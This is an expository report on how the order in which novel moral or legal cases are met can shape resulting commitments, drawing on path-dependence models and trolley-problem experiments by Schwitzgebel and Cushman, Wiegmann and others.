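# Order effects in value extension: how the sequence of novel cases shapes resulting commitments

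## What it means for values to depend on the order of cases

Value extension means applying a principle or value to a kind of case that played no part in forming it. For example, someone who thinks that promises bind has to decide whether a promise to a parent still binds after the parent's death. A court applies a rule about horse-drawn carriages to cars. An AI system that learned its standards of conduct from one collection of examples receives a request unlike any of them. Such cases usually come one at a time, and people tend to judge each with the earlier ones in mind, so the order may affect how a principle develops. The claim at issue is that extending the same starting values to the same cases in a different order can produce different values.

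### How a verdict becomes a commitment

Principles leave gaps because people form them from a limited number of cases. A novel case is one that existing principles and earlier verdicts (judgments on single cases, such as "permitted" or "forbidden") do not clearly settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, an entry on the method of adjusting principles and judgments to each other until they agree, mentions principles that cover subjects on which a person has no prior judgments, such as the ethics of generative AI. The person can then form new judgments that agree or conflict with those principles.

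Some gaps would remain however long anyone thought about them. In law, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, the arguments on two sides can be equal, or can rest on considerations that nobody can rank against each other. One possible example is someone who innocently buys stolen goods. Some legal systems make the buyer the owner and the common law does not. Arguably, the buyer and the original owner have equally good claims, so a court would make no error by choosing either.

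Whether order can matter depends on what happens after a case is decided. A commitment is a verdict or principle that someone keeps and counts in later decisions, and many verdicts never become commitments. Individuals are normally free to change their minds, and treat an old decision at most as a shortcut to the right answer. Institutions often let an old decision constrain a new one whether or not they still think it correct. In law, a precedent is a decided case that counts as a reason in deciding later ones. The argument for following precedent on grounds of equal treatment is strongest when the first court settled an open question. Because that court made no mistake, a later court that chose the other answer would treat like parties differently for no reason. So a strong reason for carrying a verdict forward applies exactly when the verdict could as easily have gone the other way.

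Reopening means judging an earlier case again in light of later ones. People and institutions differ greatly in how much reopening they allow.

### Three differences that are easy to confuse

An order effect is a difference in a judgment caused by the order in which someone considered the same cases. Path dependence is a difference that the order causes in the person's final state, meaning the verdicts and principles she carries forward after considering all the cases. Suppose she judges a petty theft more leniently because she has just heard about a brutal robbery. If a week later she judges petty theft as she always has, there was an order effect but no path dependence.

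Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, draws a similar distinction using balls in an urn. The urn starts with one maroon ball and one brown. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the opposite colour, then repeats this indefinitely. Each draw depends on the earlier ones, because drawing a maroon ball adds a brown one and makes brown more likely next time. History therefore affects individual draws but not the long-run mix of colours, which approaches half and half.

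If the person instead adds a ball of the same colour as the one drawn, the urn can settle at any proportion, such as 80% maroon in one run and 63% in another. Writers on path dependence often use this as their standard example. Page objects that order doesn't matter here, since three maroon draws and one brown leave the same balls in the urn whichever came first. The two runs diverged because they contained different draws. He calls this "phat" dependence, an anagram of path, because the set of past events matters but their sequence does not. It is easy to confuse the two when thinking about values. Two judges who hold different views after twenty years on the bench have usually heard different cases, which could explain the gap even if order had no effect.

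Different starting points are another rival explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports some questions that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggested asking when two conscientious people end up with conflicting principles: did they begin with different judgments, adjust their judgments differently along the way, or consider different principles? Only the later adjustments leave room for an effect of order as such. John Rawls, who proposed the method of reflective equilibrium, allowed that the "course of reflection itself" might influence the principles that even a single person settles on, but he set the matter aside.

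### When order cannot matter

There is an exact condition for order to be irrelevant. Let s be a state, and let U(s, c) be the state after someone adds case c to it. Order is irrelevant when

U(U(s, a), b) = U(U(s, b), a)

for every state s and every pair of cases a and b. In words, adding a and then b leaves the same state as adding b and then a. Mathematicians call this property commutativity. A condition on pairs is enough for lists of any length, because swapping neighbours repeatedly turns any order into any other, and each swap leaves the final state alone. The condition has to hold for every state because a swap late in the list happens after other cases have already changed things. The state should also contain only what later decisions draw on. A diary recording the date of each verdict would differ between the two orders, but trivially.

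Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, meets the condition. The probability of a hypothesis H after two items of evidence a and b, independent of each other once we know whether H is true, is proportional to

P(H) × P(a | H) × P(b | H),

where P(a | H), the likelihood, is the probability of observing a if H is true. Multiplication gives the same product in any order. Say H starts at even odds, item a is three times as likely if H is true as if it is false, and item b is half as likely. Someone who learns a first goes from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 0.6. Someone who learns b first drops to about 0.33 and then rises to 0.6. They disagree halfway, when they have seen different things, and agree at the end. If a and b do bear on each other, the calculation uses their joint probability given H, which is also the same either way round.

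Other reasonable-looking rules fail the test. In *The Commutativity of Evidence*, Gardiner imagines Anna, who gives a probability of 0.5 to her local cinema showing a certain film. She consults two friends, each as reliable as she is, whose probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. After each conversation she moves to the midpoint between her current view and her friend's. If she hears the doubtful friend first, she moves to 0.3 and then 0.6; in the other order, she moves to 0.7 and then 0.4. Each round of averaging halves the weight of all earlier opinions, so the last friend has the most influence. Giving her own view twice the weight of a friend's only narrows the gap, to 0.54 against 0.46. Gardiner counts this against the averaging rule, on the widely held principle that the order in which someone acquires evidence should not affect what it is reasonable for them to believe.

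The Bayesian benchmark only partly fits values, because it treats each case as evidence about something fixed. If a verdict partly creates the norm, as common-law decisions partly constitute the law, a court that decides the same cases in a different order faces a different norm by the second case. The resulting difference need not be anyone's mistake. Testing for commutativity shows whether order matters, but not whether it should.

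### Two cases on a line

The following example was invented for this report. Cases lie on a line from 0 to 10, which might represent how much of a diagnosis a doctor withholds from a patient, from nothing at 0 to everything at 10. Case 0 has already been judged permitted, and case 10 forbidden. Each new case gets the same verdict as the nearest decided case and then counts as decided itself.

Two new cases arrive, 4 and 6. If 4 comes first, it is permitted, because it is four steps from 0, which is permitted, and six from 10, which is forbidden. Case 6 is then permitted too, because it is two steps from 4 and four from 10. If 6 comes first, it is forbidden, because it is closer to 10 than to 0. Case 4 is then forbidden too, because it is two steps from 6 and four from 0. The table also gives each case's stand-alone verdict, which is the one it would get if it came before the other new cases.

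| Procedure | Case 4 | Case 6 | Border between permitted and forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, then 6 | permitted | permitted | 8 |
| 6, then 4 | forbidden | forbidden | 2 |
| Each against 0 and 10 only | permitted | forbidden | 5 |

The last column matters more than the two verdicts, because any later case between 2 and 8 will now be decided differently depending on which of the two cases came first, possibly years before. The order effect also runs in the opposite direction from Anna's, since averaging favours whatever comes last, while stored verdicts favour whatever comes first. In both orders, the first case gets the verdict it would get on its own, and the second follows it. Bayesian updating avoids this because the likelihood of each item enters the calculation unaltered, whereas here the process stores a verdict that earlier verdicts have already shaped.

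For many pairs of cases on the same line, order makes no difference. Cases 1 and 9 get the same verdicts in either order because each is right beside a settled case. Order can affect the verdicts only if two new cases would get different verdicts when each is decided alone, and at least one of them is closer to the other than to any settled case. This is more likely where few cases have been settled, as in a new field of activity.

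The dependence on order remains if a reviewer reopens the cases one at a time, setting aside each verdict and judging the case again by the same rule with everything else in place. After the order 4, 6, she reopens case 4 and finds that its nearest neighbour is now 6, which is permitted, so 4 stays permitted. Case 6 stays permitted because its nearest neighbour is 4. After the order 6, 4, both stay forbidden, again because each is the other's nearest neighbour. If she instead withdraws both verdicts and judges both cases against 0 and 10 before storing either result, 4 is permitted and 6 is forbidden regardless of the original order.

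That result is fragile, though, because if she later goes back to reviewing cases one at a time, reopening case 6 makes both permitted and reopening case 4 makes both forbidden. The outcome then depends on the order of review instead of the order of arrival.

Page states a general theorem that applies here. If a process has finitely many states, a fixed rule for moving between them, and some route from every state to every other, then in the long run it settles into a single distribution of outcomes, whatever its early history. One-at-a-time review on the line provides no route from "both permitted" to "both forbidden", so the effect of early history lasts. The ability to reopen earlier verdicts removes path dependence only if it can move someone out of her current position.

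The line also works only if everyone agrees on which things are near each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on precedent points out that knives resemble guns if the issue is weapons, and teaspoons if the issue is cutlery.

### Where the dependence comes from

List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, worked out when order can reverse a conclusion. An agent considers linked propositions one by one and has a stand-alone verdict on each, which List calls an "initial disposition". When a disposition conflicts with what the agent has already accepted, a priority-to-the-past rule keeps the old commitments and overrules the disposition, while a priority-to-the-present rule revises the old commitments. List studies the first rule, which he thinks most plausible where the law requires respect for precedent, or where going back on a decision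 would cost too much or damage the agent's credibility.

His example is a man inclined to accept four claims: young people should be free to plan their own lives after school; if they should, compulsory national service is unjustifiable; national service reduces youth crime; and if it does, it is justifiable. If he starts with freedom, he concludes that national service is unjustifiable, and later has to deny that reducing crime would justify it. If he starts with crime, he concludes that national service is justifiable, and ends by denying that young people should be free to plan their lives. Every inference is valid, and his dispositions are the same in both orders.

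List proves that two orders can lead to opposite conclusions on a proposition if and only if the agent's dispositions are inconsistent with respect to it, meaning that one consistent set of them implies the proposition and another implies its negation. The cases on the line fit this result if we treat the demand for similar treatment as a separate proposition. "Case 4 is permitted", "case 6 is forbidden" and "4 and 6 deserve the same verdict" are each plausible alone, but they cannot all be true, so whichever two the agent accepts first rule out the third. In a weaker form of order dependence, the dispositions are consistent but leave out something they imply, and the agent accepts the missing proposition under one order but not under another.

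On this account, a person whose dispositions are consistent, and who already accepts everything they imply, is immune to order effects under priority to the past. But in a novel area, people often discover only when the cases arrive that their judgments conflict, and by then some of those judgments have become commitments. List leaves it as an empirical question how often individuals fall short of this consistency and full acceptance.

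Groups are more vulnerable to path dependence than individuals because it can arise even when every member is consistent. In one of List's examples, a three-member government has a majority for each of three spending increases, on education, health and defence. All three members oppose higher taxes, and all agree that the three increases together would require them. If the government votes on taxes first, it rejects the rise and then has to refuse whichever spending increase comes last. If it votes on spending first, it approves all three increases and has to raise taxes, which every member opposed. List shows that any method of combining views that weighs members equally and always yields a complete set of decisions is path dependent for some mix of consistent opinions.

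The same model connects path dependence to order effects. *Framing as Path Dependence* (Gold and List, 2004) treats a person's answer to a "target" question as the last step in a sequence in which she also considers several background propositions. Her answer to a single question may therefore change because she considered those propositions in a different order, even if nobody observed that process.

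### Four questions for any claimed case

Experiments on moral dilemmas, the history of a legal doctrine and the training of a neural network provide very different kinds of evidence about order effects, but we can compare them by asking four questions of each.

1. **What came in a different order?** It may be cases, arguments or training examples. If the two sequences had different contents or different starting points, the comparison does not isolate order.
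2. **What did the decision-maker carry forward?** A stored verdict, a revised principle and a passing mood can all alter the next judgment, but a mood is not a commitment.
3. **Could anyone reopen earlier verdicts?** It matters whether they could do so singly or together, and whether they ever did.
4. **What differed at the end?** The answer may be one judgment, or it may be the whole set of commitments that will govern the next case.

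## The trolley experiments: does the order of cases change the principles people endorse?

Much of the experimental work on order effects in moral judgment uses trolley problems, dilemmas in which someone can save several people from a runaway vehicle by causing one death. These experiments usually record only participants' verdicts on the cases. In two studies, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman also asked participants afterwards whether they accepted a general principle relevant to the cases. A person could apply such a principle to new cases, so these answers are better evidence than the verdicts of whether order changes people's commitments.

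### Switch, Push and the Doctrine of the Double Effect

In the Switch case, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people. A bystander can flip a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the Push case, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man into the boxcar's path, which kills him but stops the boxcar. Both actions save five people and kill one, yet many people see nothing wrong with flipping the switch, while most think pushing the man is wrong.

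The orthodox explanation, which many philosophers reject, is the Doctrine of the Double Effect. It holds that harming someone as a means to a good outcome is worse than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect. Pushing the man saves the five only because the boxcar hits him, so his death is part of the means. Flipping the switch would save the five even if the side track were empty, so the death there is a side effect.

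Someone who meets both cases may feel drawn to three claims: flipping the switch is fine, pushing the man is wrong, and the two actions are morally alike. The claims cannot all be true, as in List's national service example. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, a post on Schwitzgebel's blog (2012), gives a simplified account of how people resolve this conflict. Those who see Push first condemn it and then condemn Switch as similarly bad, so they drop the first claim. Those who see Switch first approve of it but still refuse to approve of Push, so they drop the third. The doctrine gives a reason for dropping the third claim, so Schwitzgebel and Cushman expected more people to endorse the doctrine after seeing Switch first.

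### The 2012 study

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) compared professional philosophers with academics from other fields and people outside academia. Participants judged the trolley cases as well as pairs of cases about moral luck (one drunk driver hits a tree, another hits a girl) and about acts and omissions (snatching a life preserver from a drowning person, or failing to offer him one's own). They rated each action on a seven-point scale from extremely morally good to extremely morally bad.

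Order affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's. When Push came first, 73% of philosophers gave Push and Switch the same rating, compared with 54% when Switch came first. Philosophers with a PhD and a specialization or competence in ethics were no less affected by order.

At the end of the questionnaire, participants said whether using one person's death as a means of saving several is morally better than, worse than or the same as causing one death as a side effect of saving several. Among philosophers who had seen Switch first, 62% answered "worse", as the doctrine implies, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. If order made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in fifty.

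The gap grew when Schwitzgebel and Cushman also accounted for the order of the moral luck cases. When both pairs were in the order that encourages people to judge the two cases in a pair differently, 70% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine; when both were in the opposite order, 28% did. The figures for ethics PhDs were 62% and 29%. All the philosophers had seen the same cases by then. Schwitzgebel concluded that, in cases like these, philosophers use their skill less to apply principles consistently than to choose principles that rationalize verdicts that have other causes.

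That would be good evidence of path dependence, at least over the length of a questionnaire, but the other results were inconsistent. Order also affected philosophers' views on a principle about moral luck, but not on one about acts and omissions. Non-philosophers showed the opposite pattern. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also had not predicted that the order of the moral luck cases would affect endorsement of a doctrine about means and side effects, and the gap between 70% and 28% depends partly on that effect. They later described the evidence on principles as tentative and the effects as highly dependent on context.

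### The 2015 study: verdicts moved again

The philosophers whose answers shifted in the first study may not have been experts on these cases, or may have answered too quickly. Someone who has taught the trolley problem for years might be expected to have a settled answer. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested these possibilities in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 94% of them with PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. The philosophers included 104 professors specializing in ethics.

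Everyone judged Switch and one other case, in random order. The other case was Push for half the participants and Drop for the rest. In Drop, the agent pulls a lever that drops one person through a trapdoor into the boxcar's path. Drop involves no physical contact, but the death is still a means, so the doctrine implies the same judgment for Drop as for Push.

Half the participants were also asked to reflect before answering. They were to consider arguments for and against their first reaction, and how they might respond to variants of the case or other descriptions of it. They then had to wait 15 seconds before responding. Median response times roughly doubled, from 49 to 98 seconds on the first case and from 34 to 66 on the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reasoned that an expert who saw Push and thought about variants might well think of Switch before it appeared, which should shrink any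 order effect.

The order effects persisted. On average, participants rated Switch 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, on a scale where 4 meant "neither good nor bad" and higher numbers meant worse. Ratings of Push changed much less, from 5.5 when first to 5.2 when second, and ratings of Drop fell from 4.8 to 4.3. As a result, 24% of respondents rated Push and Switch alike when Switch came first, and 45% did so when it came second. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%. These percentages combine philosophers and non-philosophers.

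Reflection changed people's answers: 39% of participants in the reflection condition rated the two cases alike, compared with 54% of other participants. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that reflection reduced the order effect. They also did not find significantly smaller order effects among philosophers than among others, though the study was large enough that even a small difference would very probably have shown up in the ratings.

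Philosophers who said that they already knew the cases, had expertise on them or held a stable opinion about them were no less affected by the order. Among ethics specialists, 26% rated the two cases alike with Switch first and 56% with Switch second, compared with 42% and 52% of the other philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman urge caution about that contrast, which was not statistically significant and was one of many they examined. They also say they were surprised, and they would still not expect Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose work helped make the trolley problem famous, to change her answer with the order of the cases. Their results allow for a few people like that, but self-reported stability did not identify them.

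### The 2015 study: the doctrine did not follow

The table gives the share of participants who endorsed the doctrine in each study.

| Participants | Switch first | Push or Drop first |
|---|---|---|
| 2012: philosophers | 62% | 46% |
| 2012: philosophers, with the moral luck pair ordered to favour the same answer | 70% | 28% |
| 2012: ethics PhDs, with both pairs ordered in this way | 62% | 29% |
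| 2015: philosophers | 59% | 62% |
| 2015: non-philosophers | 51% | 58% |
| 2015: the 66 philosophers in conditions closest to 2012 | 55% | 54% |

In 2015 the philosophers' endorsements barely differed, and the small difference was in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Non-philosophers were somewhat more likely to endorse the doctrine after seeing Push or Drop first, which was also contrary to the prediction. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had found the same thing in 2012 and had no explanation for it. They also asked about a second principle, on whether it is worse to harm someone face to face than in a less personal way, and order had no detectable effect on the answers.

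For the question of whether order changes values, this null result matters more than the successful replication of the verdict effect. Someone who rates Switch a point more harshly just after Push may return to her usual rating by next month. Accepting the doctrine would affect many more of her judgments. It would give her a reason to judge the bombing of a weapons factory that also kills civilians less harshly than the bombing of civilians to break a country's morale, even if she has never thought about either. If the order of two trolley cases could decide whether she accepts the doctrine, it could also decide her verdicts on many cases she hasn't yet met. The 2012 study suggested that it could, at least for a while, but the 2015 study does not support that.

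The null result is also fairly informative. The confidence interval for the philosophers runs from 12 points lower endorsement with Switch first to 6 points higher, which excludes the 16-point gap of 2012. The philosophers' verdicts also moved less this time, but that does not seem to be enough to explain the result. The share of philosophers rating the cases alike rose by about 14 points, compared with 19 in 2012. This estimate combines the figures for ethics specialists and other philosophers, and assumes that each group split evenly between the two orders. If endorsement had tracked verdicts in the same proportion as before, it would have moved by about 12 points in the same direction as in 2012, which is still outside the interval.

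Schwitzgebel and Cushman nonetheless have reasons not to consider the question settled. The second study left out the first study's moral luck and act–omission cases, put half the participants in the reflection condition, and placed two other problems between the trolley cases and the questions about principles. In these problems, participants chose between rescue programmes whose outcomes were described to some as lives saved and to others as deaths. A third of the philosophers also said they knew of earlier research on how philosophers respond to trolley problems. Of those who did not, only 66 judged Push without instructions to reflect. Their answers show no effect, but the interval for such a small group runs from −26 to +23 points, which includes the original 16.

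So the 2012 result may have been due to chance, or a real effect that occurs only under particular conditions. Even if it was real, an effect that disappears when the questionnaire changes this much is weak evidence that order shapes lasting values.

### Do people fit their principles to their verdicts?

According to the rationalization account, order first changes how differently people judge the two cases, and people then pick a principle that fits the difference. Both studies support the first step. The 2015 study also allows a separate test of the second, because some participants saw Push and others saw Drop, which changes the gap between verdicts independently of order.

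Participants judged Push more harshly than Drop, and so saw a bigger difference between Push and Switch than between Drop and Switch. Among non-philosophers, 60% of those who saw Push endorsed the doctrine, compared with 50% of those who saw Drop. Physical contact is irrelevant under the doctrine, so it gives no reason for this difference in endorsement. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that people who saw a large difference between the cases found the doctrine a convenient way to explain it, although the pushing accounted for part of that difference. Among philosophers, the figures were 63% and 57%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Philosophers did differ on the principle about personal harm. Of those who saw Drop, 32% said that harming someone face to face is morally better than harming them at a distance, compared with 22% of those who saw Push.

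These results suggest that the cases people have just considered can affect which principles they endorse. But the two groups had considered different cases, so this is an effect of the set of cases, in Page's terms, and we can't infer from it whether their sequence matters.

The non-philosophers' results are also hard to reconcile with the account as a whole. If people endorse the doctrine to explain a gap between their verdicts, anything that widens the gap should raise endorsement. But endorsement was higher when they saw Push instead of Drop, which widened the gap, and lower when they saw Switch first, which also widened it. A vivid case may affect the later answer directly, without people trying to justify their earlier ratings, but neither study can settle that.

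It is also unclear whether fitting principles to verdicts is a fault. Jeremy Pierce, commenting on Schwitzgebel's post, asked how it differs from looking for the principle that underlies one's judgments, which some philosophers regard as the right method. It also resembles one half of reflective equilibrium. Schwitzgebel replied that someone may reach a true principle by rationalizing and even defend it soundly, but he worried that the principles seemed to vary with influences the philosophers themselves would disown. His worry depends on endorsements varying with order, so it weakens if the 2012 result does not hold up.

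### When an earlier case is evidence about a later one

The argument so far has assumed that order should be irrelevant. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, object that psychologists use the term "order effect" for two different things. An updating effect appears when researchers measure judgments partway through the sequence, so that the people they compare have seen different cases. A genuine ordering effect appears when everyone has seen all the cases and their judgments still depend on the sequence. The Bayesian reasoners in the previous section showed only an updating effect, since they disagreed halfway through but agreed at the end.

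The change in ratings of Switch is an updating effect by this definition, because people who judge it second have already thought about Push. Perhaps Push makes them notice something they would otherwise have overlooked. Sam Rickless, another commenter on Schwitzgebel's post, suggested that people who see Switch first focus on the fact that the agent diverts an existing threat, while people who have just seen Push focus on the fact that he acts. If the fact that he acts matters, the harsher verdict on Switch could be the better one.

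Horne and Livengood argue that a judgment's sensitivity to earlier cases alone gives no reason to distrust it, though they do not claim that such judgments are reliable. A rule against trusting any judgment that order can influence would also apply to memory, testimony and perception. Sometimes the sequence is part of the evidence, as when a child sees her mother laugh and then scowl.

Probably few of the philosophers learned anything new from Push. In the 2015 study, 77% said they already knew both trolley problems and the doctrine, and their verdicts moved at least as much as those of the other philosophers. But a case can also remind people of a consideration they already know. A reminder that fades would produce this kind of order effect without changing their values.

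If Horne and Livengood are right, much less of the evidence bears on path dependence. This doubt extends to the comparison of how many people rated the two cases alike, because each participant gave one of the two ratings before seeing the other case. Those who saw Switch first rated it 3.2 on average before seeing Push. If asked again at the end, they might have moved to about 4.2, in line with the other group, or stayed at 3.2 out of loyalty to their first answer. Only staying at 3.2 would look like a commitment. Schwitzgebel and Cushman collected one rating of each case, so participants had no chance to revise their first rating after giving the second.

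The objection does not apply to the questions about principles, because participants answered them after seeing all the cases. The 2012 difference between 62% and 46% therefore counts as a genuine ordering effect by Horne and Livengood's own definition, but it did not replicate.

### Later experiments, and whether anything lasts

Later work has strengthened the evidence that order affects verdicts. Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, gave Switch and Push to 162 people recruited online. Participants found flipping the switch less acceptable if they had seen Push first, but their judgments of Push did not depend on order. When a trapdoor replaced the push, order still affected how differently people judged the two cases, but less, and judgments of neither case shifted significantly on their own.

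The same researchers then replaced the victims with teacups. When they asked whether the agent should break one cup to save five, order affected judgments of both cases, moving each towards the other. When they asked whether breaking the cup violated a household rule, order had no detectable effect. Mihailov and colleagues conclude from their experiments as a whole that judgments about rule violations can show order effects too, so this result doesn't establish that applying a stated rule protects people from them.

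*Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) reports five studies in which 1,023 participants, mostly laypeople, decided pairs of life-or-death legal cases. Within each pair, order affected verdicts on one case but not the other. Sometimes the affected verdict shifted away from the one before it. A wish to appear consistent cannot easily explain that shift, because it would bring the second verdict closer to the first.

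Newer evidence on expertise is slightly more favorable to philosophers, although it concerns wording and not order. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five effects, such as whether judgments change when a question describes an outcome as five swimmers saved or as one fisherman killed. All participants saw the five scenarios in the same order. Overall, irrelevant features influenced both groups, and the somewhat larger effect among laypeople could have been chance. The saved-or-killed wording had a significant effect only on laypeople. Horvath and Wiegmann regard this as a genuine advantage for the philosophers, but acknowledge that it would not remain significant after correcting for multiple tests. Any protection that expertise offers may therefore be limited to particular biases, which would have to be identified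 by testing.

There is much less evidence about whether these order effects last. Schwitzgebel and Cushman questioned each participant only once, so neither study can show whether the answers would have been the same days or weeks later. Schwitzgebel worries that philosophers' opinions are unstable and may change from one occasion to the next. He does not think that one questionnaire changes them permanently. Such instability would be a serious problem for anyone who builds theories on these opinions, but it is close to the opposite of path dependence, in which an early accident becomes fixed.

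Horne and other colleagues did find a change that lasted several hours. They had people rate their agreement with a utilitarian principle and then consider Transplant, a dilemma in which a surgeon could kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five. Most people reject this, and afterwards participants agreed less with the principle. Horne and Livengood point out that the researchers hid both the principle and the dilemma among many others, which makes it unlikely that participants remembered their first rating and adjusted it. But the experiment did not test whether the effect depends on considering Transplant before or after another case.

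Schwitzgebel and Cushman also took a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem to see whether the order in which authors present the cases correlates with the views they defend. Schwitzgebel reports that they saw no strong relationship. Even a strong one would have been hard to interpret, since an author who already holds a view can choose the order that makes it most persuasive.

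## The loop case: one new dilemma judged after different predecessors

Most philosophers had verdicts on Switch and Push long before anyone ran an experiment on them, so a dilemma on which opinion is divided is a better test of how earlier cases affect a new one. Judith Jarvis Thomson published one in 1985, a variant of Switch called the loop case. The side track curves round and rejoins the main line, so a trolley sent down it would hit the five from the other side, but a large man is standing on the side track and his body would stop it. The question is whether a bystander may turn the trolley.

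Thomson proposed testing whether an agent uses someone to save others by asking whether the agent could still save the five if that person vanished just before the agent acted. The bystander in Switch could, but the surgeon in Transplant could not, because he needs the person's organs. The bystander in Loop could not either, because the trolley would come round and kill the five.

### Why Loop was a hard case for the doctrine

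*The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (Liao 2008) points out that the Doctrine of Double Effect seems to capture the usual verdicts on Switch and Push neatly. In Loop, however, the trolley has to hit the man for the five to survive, so the doctrine implies that turning it is as wrong as pushing the man in Push. Yet the bystander does exactly what he does in Switch, and the only relevant change is some extra track. Thomson thought the extra track could not make a major moral difference and concluded that the bystander may turn the trolley, though she acknowledged that some people feel more uneasy about Loop. Loop counts as a novel case because the doctrine and the most similar decided case, Switch, support opposite verdicts.

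In *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem*, Otsuka (2008) reports that most moral philosophers who gave an opinion in print agreed with Thomson, and that many came to regard Loop as a decisive objection to explaining trolley judgments by the Doctrine of Double Effect. Frances Kamm responded with a replacement, the Doctrine of Triple Effect, which separates acting in order to produce an effect from acting because the effect will occur. Suppose someone throws a party for fun, but only because she expects her guests to help clean up afterwards. She doesn't throw the party in order to get the cleaning done. Similarly, Kamm thinks, the bystander turns the trolley because it will hit the man, but not in order to hit him. Otsuka argues that Kamm fails to separate the looping cases from Push, and doubts that anyone else will succeed.

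If philosophers had judged Loop impermissible, it would have been one more case that fit the Doctrine of the Double Effect, rather than a reason to replace it.

### Otsuka's conjecture

Otsuka suggested that the accepted verdict might have arisen because Thomson introduced Loop alongside Switch. He imagined philosophers instead starting with his own Loop-Bridge case, alongside a case like Push. In Loop-Bridge, the movement of the diverted trolley helps to make someone fall from a bridge, and his body then stops the trolley. Philosophers who started with these cases might have judged it wrong to turn the trolley in looping cases generally.

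He cited two pieces of evidence in a comment on *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*. The first came from a lecture course in which he presented a version of Push and then Loop-Bridge before the students had seen Switch. On a show of hands, most of those willing to give an opinion called each killing impermissible, though the majority was smaller for Loop-Bridge. The second came from an online test run by the psychologist Marc Hauser. About 90% of respondents permitted turning the trolley in Switch and about 90% condemned pushing someone off a bridge, but respondents split roughly evenly on a case modelled on Loop. Hauser counted only the first case each person saw, so no earlier case in the test influenced these verdicts.

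The show of hands is weak evidence because no other class saw Switch first, and because Loop-Bridge differs from Loop in ways that might matter. The even split is more interesting. If people divide equally over Loop when they haven't seen another case first, we need to explain why published philosophers mostly permit it. One possible explanation is that the philosophers had seen Switch first, but they had also read Thomson's argument about the extra track and may have found it convincing.

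That argument can run in either direction, though. Three claims are jointly inconsistent: turning the trolley in Switch is permissible, killing one person as a means of saving five is wrong, and the extra track makes no moral difference. Someone who has already accepted the first and third will permit Loop and give up the second, while someone who has already accepted the second and third will condemn Loop and then have to condemn Switch too. Inconsistency of this kind makes order matter in List's model. Otsuka's conjecture could therefore be right even if every philosopher involved reasoned carefully.

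### Judging Loop after Switch or after Push

Liao, Wiegmann and colleagues (2011), in *Putting the Trolley in Order*, tested how context affects verdicts on Loop, using a version in which the agent diverts the trolley by pushing a button. A larger share of participants agreed that diverting the trolley was permissible when Loop followed Switch than when it followed Push. Liao and colleagues argue that this order effect undermines the use of intuitions about Loop as evidence, which would remove a standard objection to the Doctrine of the Double Effect without showing that the doctrine is true.

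This result is the most direct support for Otsuka, but it is an updating effect in Horne and Livengood's sense, so it doesn't show that people who had considered Switch, Push and Loop in different orders would still disagree after thinking about all three. It also doesn't show whether the groups differed because Switch made people more willing to permit Loop, because Push made them less willing, or both. Otsuka's account of what actually happened depends on Switch having raised approval of Loop, while his imagined alternative history depends on something like Push lowering it.

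### Condemnation carries over, approval does not

Evidence from other trolley cases suggests that most of the movement is downward. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, gave 50 people five dilemmas in which someone can save three railway workers by causing one death. Between Push and Switch they placed three intermediate cases:

- Trapdoor: a button drops a person from a bridge into the train's path.
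- Occupied train: the agent diverts another train, with a person inside, to block the first.
- Empty train: the agent diverts an empty train to block the first, and it runs over someone on the connecting track.

Half the participants saw the cases in order from Push to Switch, and half saw them from Switch to Push. They rated each action before seeing the next, on a scale from 1 (the agent should "not at all" do it) to 6 ("absolutely"). They could not change earlier ratings. A separate group of 100 students had each rated only one case, with 20 students per case. The table gives the average ratings.

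| | Push | Trapdoor | Occupied train | Empty train | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged alone | 1.95 | 3.40 | 4.15 | 4.40 | 4.45 |
| Starting with Switch | 2.16 | 3.24 | 3.84 | 3.84 | 4.08 |
| Starting with Push | 2.16 | 2.12 | 2.52 | 2.52 | 2.68 |

People who started with Switch gave the cases roughly the same ratings they received when presented alone. People who started with Push rated everything else much lower, and most of them disapproved even of Switch. The average rating for Push was identical in both orders. Of the 20 people who began by disapproving of Push, 17 still disapproved when they reached Switch. Of the 17 who began by approving of Switch, only six still approved when they reached Push.

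Wiegmann and colleagues found signs of this asymmetry in older studies. In one from 2008, 94% of participants accepted flipping the switch when that case came first and 78% when it followed Push, while acceptance of pushing was 46% in one order and 48% in the other. They also reanalysed 1996 data from Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill, who had asked people to rate agreement from −5 to +5. Switch averaged 2.9 when it came first but 1.5 after two medical cases in which saving five patients kills a healthy person. Ratings of the medical cases hardly changed. Results like these had led Wiegmann and colleagues to expect order to affect judgements only of actions that people approve of in isolation. Because judgements of Trapdoor also shifted, they revised the condition to require only that people condemn a case less than the one before it.

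They attribute their unusually large effect to the small steps between cases, which made it hard to see each action as fundamentally different from the last. This is plausible, but they did not vary the size of the steps, and some later evidence counts against it. In two online experiments with no cases between Push and Switch, judging Push first still lowered the average rating for Switch to 3.28 and 3.37, just below the midpoint of the same scale. These drops of about 0.7 and 1.0 points were smaller than the 1.4 in the earlier study, but the participants also came from a different population.

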